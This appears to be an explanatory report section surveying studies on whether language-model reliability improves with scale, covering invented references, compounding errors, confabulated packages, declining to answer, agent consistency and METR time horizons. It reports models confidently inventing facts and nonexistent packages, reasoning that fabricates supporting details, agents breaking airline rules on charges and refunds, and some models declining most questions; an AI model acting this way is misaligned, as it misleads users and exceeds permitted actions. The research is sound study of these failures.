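The early warnings also barely covered how many people would use such programs. Lin and colleagues thought people might be reluctant to use models in fields like medicine and law without clear evidence that the models were truthful. Bender and colleagues worried about people with no interest in the truth, such as extremist recruiters or sellers of term papers. But ChatGPT attracted a huge number of users within months of its release in November 2022, and many of them were asking ordinary questions and wanted true answers.

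## Whether reliability improves with scale

Two models with the same average score can differ greatly in reliability, which covers how consistently a model succeeds when it repeats a task and how well its stated confidence predicts its failures. Some people expect reliability to follow capability with a delay, because a model that never makes a mistake is also consistent and can safely claim certainty. Others think reliability is a separate quantity that can stay flat or even fall while average scores rise, and that developers have to measure and improve it directly.

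Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that reliability is separate from accuracy. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be reliable, but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making the tests harder. An agent that always fails at the same 40% of its tasks is easier to use than one that fails at a random 40%, because its user can learn which tasks not to give it instead of having to check everything.

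Small differences in reliability matter most on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). For a 90% chance, it can fail on only about one step in 950. Real agents can do better or worse than this formula implies, as the earlier tests of it showed.

The idea that size might make models less reliable became well known in 2024, when Zhou and colleagues published *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* in Nature. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) summarises their finding as larger models becoming more capable while giving confidently wrong answers. Measurements of newer models are more mixed.

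### Recall of facts

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Invented references are a familiar kind of confabulation and are easy to check. An automatic service looked up all 8,913 references and compared details such as title, authors and year with those of real publications. The researchers multiplied each reference's accuracy score, between 0 and 1, by a score for its relevance to the topic.

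They then fitted a law to 16 models from four families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log P + 0.46 log S − 5.19)

- P is the number of parameters in billions.
- S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, a public catalogue. It stands in for how often the topic appears in the training data, which the researchers could not see.
- σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the hinted scaling law, and the logarithms are to base ten.

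The table shows what the formula predicts.

| Works on the topic | 4 billion parameters | 40 billion | 400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.81 |

By this formula, making a model ten times larger compensates for a topic having about 1,600 times fewer works. In the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, ten times the parameters raised average quality by 0.22 to 0.24. The gain for Qwen was 0.37, partly because its smallest model got almost nothing right.

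Smith and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of signal and noise. A network stores more facts than it has separate directions to store them in, so the facts interfere with one another. A fact that appears often in training leaves a stronger signal, and a larger network has less interference. The researchers say that this account motivated their formula but does not prove it. The account does fit another of their findings, that larger models could recall less-cited papers. The median paper recalled correctly had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

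At the bottom of the range, models filled in a template. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave nine references on political science, eight of which were the same 1971 book listed under different years. At the top, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81, and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 0.847. DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores varied widely by topic, from 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, to 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has only 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rural topic, roughly 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has. Their published constants give about 33 trillion, but both figures are far outside the range they fitted.

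These results support the view that reliability comes with a delay, at least for recall. As they scale, models get common topics right first and rarer ones later, although the delay for the rarest may be very long. This agrees with the singleton bound, which also implies that a base model's errors occur among rare facts.

The law could help forecasters somewhat, but size and topic together explain only 60% of the variation. Models of the same size differed in quality by up to 0.23, about the usual gain from a tenfold increase in size. The study also covers only English references and compares existing models instead of varying one thing at a time. One author co-founded the service that graded the references. The other four checked the service against human judgements without him and found that the two agreed 94% of the time and that the service never passed an invented reference as real.

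The prompt asked for ten references and no commentary, so a model that could recall only four could not indicate this in its output without breaking the instructions. The scores therefore measure how much models can recall and don't show whether they would indicate gaps in their knowledge if allowed to.

In some older models, accuracy on certain questions did not improve with size. In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Marín (2025) tested two model families with up to 30 billion parameters on 250 mathematics questions from MMLU. Accuracy stayed at about 20%, below the chance level of 25%, even though the loss on the answers fell by 31%. Marín ran these experiments in January 2024. Later models did far better at mathematics, so the ceiling was not permanent.

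### Errors within a long answer

People often ask models for a page of text rather than a single fact. Chakrabarti had 11 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters write long answers about people and other subjects. Claude then split each answer into factual claims and checked them against web pages. The results below are for the Qwen3 family on one of three sets of prompts. The end rates are approximate because they combine figures from two statistical fits.

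| Parameters | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | Unsupported claims at the end | Claims supported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | About 72% | 37% |
| 4 billion | 27% | 87% | About 49% | 59% |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | About 28% | 75% |

The largest model's opening claims were far more accurate, but its error rate more than doubled over the course of an answer. Chakrabarti concludes from this relative rise that larger models are less reliable. A reader of these answers would probably disagree, since the largest model was more accurate at both the start and the end. The same increase in percentage points is also a larger relative rise when the starting rate is lower. Going from 10% to 20% doubles the error rate, while going from 60% to 70% raises it by only a sixth. Measured in points, the increase in the table is largest for the 4-billion-parameter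 model, and on a set of prompts about people's lives, the increase also stopped growing steadily with model size beyond 4 billion parameters.

Chakrabarti also measured how often one unsupported claim followed another, using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. In the smallest model, a claim was unsupported 74% of the time after a supported claim and 80% of the time after an unsupported one. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 29% and 50%. The ratio of the second figure to the first rose from 1.08 to 1.71, which Chakrabarti takes as evidence that errors compound more in larger models.

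However, that ratio cannot exceed 1/0.74, or 1.35, when 74% of claims are wrong anyway. Odds have no such ceiling, and an unsupported claim multiplied the odds of another by about 1.4, 2.3, 2.3 and 2.4 in the models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Nearly all the increase was between the two smallest models. Some of the clustering may also arise because some parts of a subject are harder than others, so several claims in a row fail for the same reason.

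An experiment gives better evidence that mistakes cause further mistakes. Chakrabarti compared each model's next-token probabilities with those of a larger model from the same family. Where the two disagreed strongly, Chakrabarti made the smaller model less likely to choose tokens with an unusual amount of disagreement, while keeping the average disagreement the same. Across six models, this removed 35 to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. Anyone who has the larger model could use it instead, so the method is not a practical remedy.

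Once the model had started to make things up, its uncertainty also became a weaker sign of fabrication. Semantic entropy, a common detector, measures how much the meanings of several generated answers differ. It was about 30% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first one, although the later claims were much more numerous.

The work has a single author, no human checked Claude's labels, and the models ran with their reasoning mode off. It still suggests that finding one false claim is a stronger reason to check the next in a good model's answer than in a very small model's, where most claims are wrong anyway.

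### Impossible requests and plausible inventions

A model can also confabulate because a request has no right answer. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 openly available models 270 programming requests that nobody could satisfy. Some violated a theorem or had contradictory requirements, such as exactly counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a software package or feature that does not exist. The table gives the share of responses in which models invented something.

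| Size of model | Impossible in theory | Nonexistent packages and features | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models were much better at recognising impossible requests, but only somewhat better at recognising requests about things that don't exist. When asked to use an invented JavaScript package called "dotenv-vault-lite", the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real. An attacker could exploit this by publishing a malicious package under a name that models tend to accept or invent.

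A likely reason for the difference is that textbooks explain famous impossibility results, while hardly anybody writes that a particular package does not exist. A model has to infer that from never having seen the name, but an unfamiliar name may just as well belong to a real, obscure package. Models did better when the flaw was visible, inventing something for 14% of requests with a misspelled package name and 94% of requests with a correctly spelled but fictional JavaScript package.

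The comparison by size has several weaknesses. The small models date from 2023 and 2024 and the large ones from 2025 and 2026, so newer training could explain part of the improvement. Dasu and colleagues also ran the 12 smallest models compressed to four bits per parameter, and they tested no closed models, such as GPT-5 or Claude. The fairest comparison is between the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of gpt-oss. Both invented something in 46% of their responses. The larger one did slightly better on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and no better on nonexistent packages and features (80% against 79%).

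Wording also mattered, with models inventing something 64% of the time when asked for internal documentation and 44% of the time when asked a casual question. Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15% for differences between models. A forecast of how often a model will confabulate therefore needs to specify what people will ask and how they will phrase it.

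Models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests. Stronger models also gave warnings more often. The three that invented least attached a warning to 29% of their inventions, compared with 4% for the two that invented most. In the cases with a warning, the model had apparently detected a problem and written the code anyway, which suggests that better training could prevent some of the errors without giving the model new knowledge.

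### Accuracy and willingness to answer

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it incorrectly or decline to answer. The share of wrong answers can fall because the model knows more or because it declines more often. A benchmark that reports only one number does not distinguish between these causes.

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave factual questions to 14 reasoning models without search access, told most of them to answer only when sure, and varied how long the models reasoned. Longer reasoning is a different kind of scale because it adds computation when the model is used instead of during training.

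Longer reasoning rarely helped the models recall more. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens with almost no change in accuracy. In several models, the share of wrong answers rose. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it rose by more than 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one case, its reasoning began with "maybe in 2005", added invented supporting details, and ended with fair confidence in that date, which was wrong.

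Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers when it reasoned for longer, but in 93% of the cases where an error disappeared on SimpleQA, the model declined to answer instead of answering correctly. So a lower error rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model knows more.

A prompt can also easily change how willing a model is to answer. When told to answer only if sure, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of the questions, so Zhao and colleagues removed that instruction for those two models. One sentence in a prompt can change a model's confabulation rate more than a new generation of models might, so forecasts of that rate need to state the instructions used, and comparisons between models should use the same ones.

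Some tests now give credit for declining to answer. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asks for three facts about a person or thing, such as Robin Williams's occupation, birthplace and children. A model gets up to three points for correct facts, one point for declining, and none if it describes the wrong person or thing. Declining therefore scores higher only when the model would average less than one correct fact by answering. This reduces the reward for guessing that Kalai and colleagues criticised, but a model that would average one and a half correct facts still scores higher by answering, even if the other half of its answer is false.

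Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why longer reasoning did so little. If nothing in a question helps to work out the answer, as with a stranger's birthday, a model that reasons for longer only reprocesses what it already contains. Search can add the missing information, as can a program that checks package names against an official registry. But this check would miss some inventions. Dasu and colleagues found that 47% of the inventions used something nonexistent that would stop the code from running. In another 43%, the code used only real components and could run, but the comments or explanation made a false claim about it.

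### Agents that repeat the same task

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents that can look things up and act on what they find. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, an agent deals with a simulated airline's customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

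Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. To score consistency on a task, the researchers doubled the success rate, subtracted 1 and squared the result. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds all five times or fails all five times. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

Consistency was low for all the models and improved little over the two years. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task and so vary more between attempts.

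Another possible explanation is that the measure rewards consistent failure, so a model can become less consistent as it gets better at a task. Success rates of 10% and 90% both give a score of 0.64 over many attempts, while a rate of 50% gives zero. The score could therefore stay flat even as models progress from reliable failure to reliable success. The researchers note that some models were more consistent on the hardest GAIA tasks, probably because they nearly always failed them. The share of tasks that an agent completes in all five attempts would be more informative for a user who wants a job done.

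How well agents recognized their own failures also depends on the measure. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude, although most agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. But on GAIA, newer models were not clearly better at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, and some were worse. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence reports don't help the user decide which results to check.

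Other aspects of reliability varied just as much. Most agents performed well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the data format, but many still did worse when the instructions were reworded. Recent models broke the airline's rules less often. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

If reliability followed capability, these parts should have improved together, though perhaps at different speeds. The researchers think developers may have trained specifically for calibration and safety, but companies don't publish enough about their training to confirm this. If so, a forecaster would need to know what developers are trying to improve, which a scaling curve doesn't show.

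The overall score, which averages these measures, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA over 24 months. Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general, and the τ-bench results are imprecise because they come from only 26 tasks. The researchers also used only one software setup per benchmark. They corrected an error in the consistency calculation in an earlier version of the paper.

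How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether anyone checks its work. Programmers can benefit from an assistant that fails one time in ten because they review its code before using it. The same failure rate could be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds without supervision.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons allow a direct test of whether higher reliability follows after a delay. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model's 80% horizon as well as the 50% horizon explained earlier. The forum post *tdko's shortform* collects METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5.

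| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | About 6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | About 5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | About 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | About 70 minutes | About 10 |

Both horizons have grown. In under three years, the 80% horizon increased more than a hundredfold, from 37 seconds to about 70 minutes. This strongly suggests that reliability has improved along with capability.

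Judging by the same figures, 80% reliability arrives somewhere between six months and a year after 50% reliability. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was shorter than o3's 50% horizon from ten months earlier. By May, the best 80% horizon was 3.1 hours, which was longer than GPT-5's 50% horizon from the previous August but shorter than Claude Opus 4.5's from November, which was 4 hours 49 minutes. The comparison is rough because METR has updated its set of tasks in the meantime.

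The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons seems to have widened with Claude Opus 4.6, but this may not mean much because the estimate of its 50% horizon is very uncertain. Both horizons also come from the same fitted curve, so a few odd failures on easy tasks can flatten the curve and shorten the 80% horizon. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* points out that Grok 4 failed some tasks that take a person seconds or a couple of minutes. The commenter thinks Claude Opus 4.5 would have had a much longer 80% horizon if it had succeeded at every task under a minute.

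The curve becomes even less trustworthy at higher levels of reliability. Extending it to 99% gives a horizon of about 29 seconds for GPT-5 and 19 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6, which would make the newer model worse even though it is far ahead at both 50% and 80%. More likely, a single curve does not describe a model's rare failures on short tasks and its frequent failures on long ones equally well.

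People fail at long tasks too, so a fixed success rate may be the wrong standard. Another LessWrong post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, instead defines a model's horizon as the task length at which its success rate falls below that of people. This horizon depends heavily on how well people do. If people with good incentives did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks as the people METR tested, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be only 36 minutes. The post advises against reading too much into trends at any fixed level of reliability.

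Measuring high reliability also requires many trials. A model that fails 1% of the time has an 18% chance of completing 170 tasks, the number in METR's earlier set, without a failure. It would take about 300 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Tasks that take a person a day are expensive to create and time, so test sets contain relatively few of them. Forecasters therefore have the least data on high reliability at long tasks, which is what an agent working without supervision would most need.
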